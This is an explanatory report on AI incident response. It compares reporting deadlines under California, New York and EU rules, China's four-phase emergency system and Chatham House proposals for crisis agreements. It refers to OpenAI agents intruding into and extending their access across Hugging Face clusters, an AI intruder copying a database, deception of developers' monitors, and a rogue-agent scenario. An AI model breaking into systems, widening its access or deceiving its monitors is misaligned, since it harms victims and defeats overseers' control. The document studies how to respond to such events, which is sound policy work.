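| Under 1 hour | An AI intruder breaks in and copies a database (Sysdig's case) |
| 5 h 34 min | OpenAI begins stopping its agents after the alert of 19 July |
| Under 13 hours | Agents extend their access across Hugging Face's clusters |
| 24 hours | California's deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 2 days | EU code's deadline for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
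| 57 h 36 min | Hugging Face's response time, from the first leak of data to the last recorded action |
| 72 hours | New York's deadline for safety incidents |
| 5 days | EU code's deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| 15 days | California's deadline for other critical safety incidents, and the limit in the AI Kill Switch Act |

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers send most reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires, but they report imminent dangers to the appropriate police or public safety agency. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must show another way that they meet the AI Act's binding requirements.

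Reports can arrive later than the deadlines suggest, because a developer has to learn of an incident before it can report it. OpenAI linked its agents to the activity at Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after their last recorded action there. A 24-hour deadline starting then would have required a report by 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public anyway.

Some incidents would not require a report. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer's monitors counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that the July intrusion qualified on neither ground.

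These laws will therefore rarely help anyone stop an attack in progress. They could help afterwards, when responders are looking for remaining copies or other victims. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both reported to one agency with the expertise to compare their accounts, the agency might have connected the two. But reports may go to authorities in California, New York or the EU, and the victim of an attack may have no duty under AI law to report at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) adds that agencies need to be able to assess claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances.

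Congress may change the state rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would keep stricter state laws and override weaker ones, but no new bill text has followed. A single national office for incident reports would be an improvement if it set a short reporting deadline and passed urgent warnings to CERTs.

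### China's four phases

China manages AI risks through the system it uses for other disasters. Zhang and colleagues report that its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services.

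Under the guidelines, a company that runs a chatbot would prepare for emergencies in advance and use software to monitor the model's inputs and outputs. If someone tampered with the model, the company would assess the severity, contain the problem quickly and later review its response. The technical steps are much like those in NIST's guide. The main difference is that Chinese officials already use the four phases for floods and epidemics, so they would not have to invent a chain of command for AI. China's Cybersecurity Law also lets the State Council, its cabinet, restrict network communications in a region during a major security incident.

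The system is less ready for a rogue AI than this suggests. According to Zhang and colleagues, current rules mostly cover harmful content and ordinary security, while measures to prevent a catastrophe remain underdeveloped. They want developers to commit to specific safeguards before their models reach dangerous levels of ability. The guidelines are written for companies that provide AI services, so, like the American bill, they may not cover a model that a developer is still testing internally. A single chain of command can also be slow if local officials are reluctant to pass on bad news, as some were in Wuhan at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

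### Agreements to have ready

Chatham House expects governments to have too little time in an AI crisis to negotiate from scratch, and recommends that they draft agreements now and keep them ready until there is the political will to sign. Diplomats did this under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The United States had fully drafted an amendment on a group of refrigerant gases years before countries agreed on it in Kigali in 2016. A draft agreement for AI might list the events that oblige a country to warn others and the machines it would then shut down. However, Chatham House does not expect binding global agreements on controlling autonomous systems for decades.

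Chatham House also wants each government to have emergency powers that start automatically under conditions set in advance. These powers would let officials demand data from companies quickly and impose temporary restrictions, within limits that courts could enforce. Automatic activation would save the time a committee might spend debating whether the situation was serious enough. But responders would need conditions they could recognise in the first hours, such as confirmed theft of a model's weights.

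For technical help, Chatham House suggests teams of experts from allied countries, organised through the network of AI security institutes. These institutes already test models together and have agreements with leading developers, so a British team could advise a Canadian one without first establishing trust. Such teams would be easiest to set up between countries that already share intelligence.

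China would probably be outside those teams, but RAND's participants considered its rapid cooperation essential against a rogue agent. For countries that do not trust one another, Chatham House proposes a direct line between decision-makers, like the one Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Either government could ask the other to isolate a particular data centre and see whether it did, although this would not prove who had launched an attack. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, Washington would have needed such a line in the first week, while it still suspected that Beijing was the attacker.
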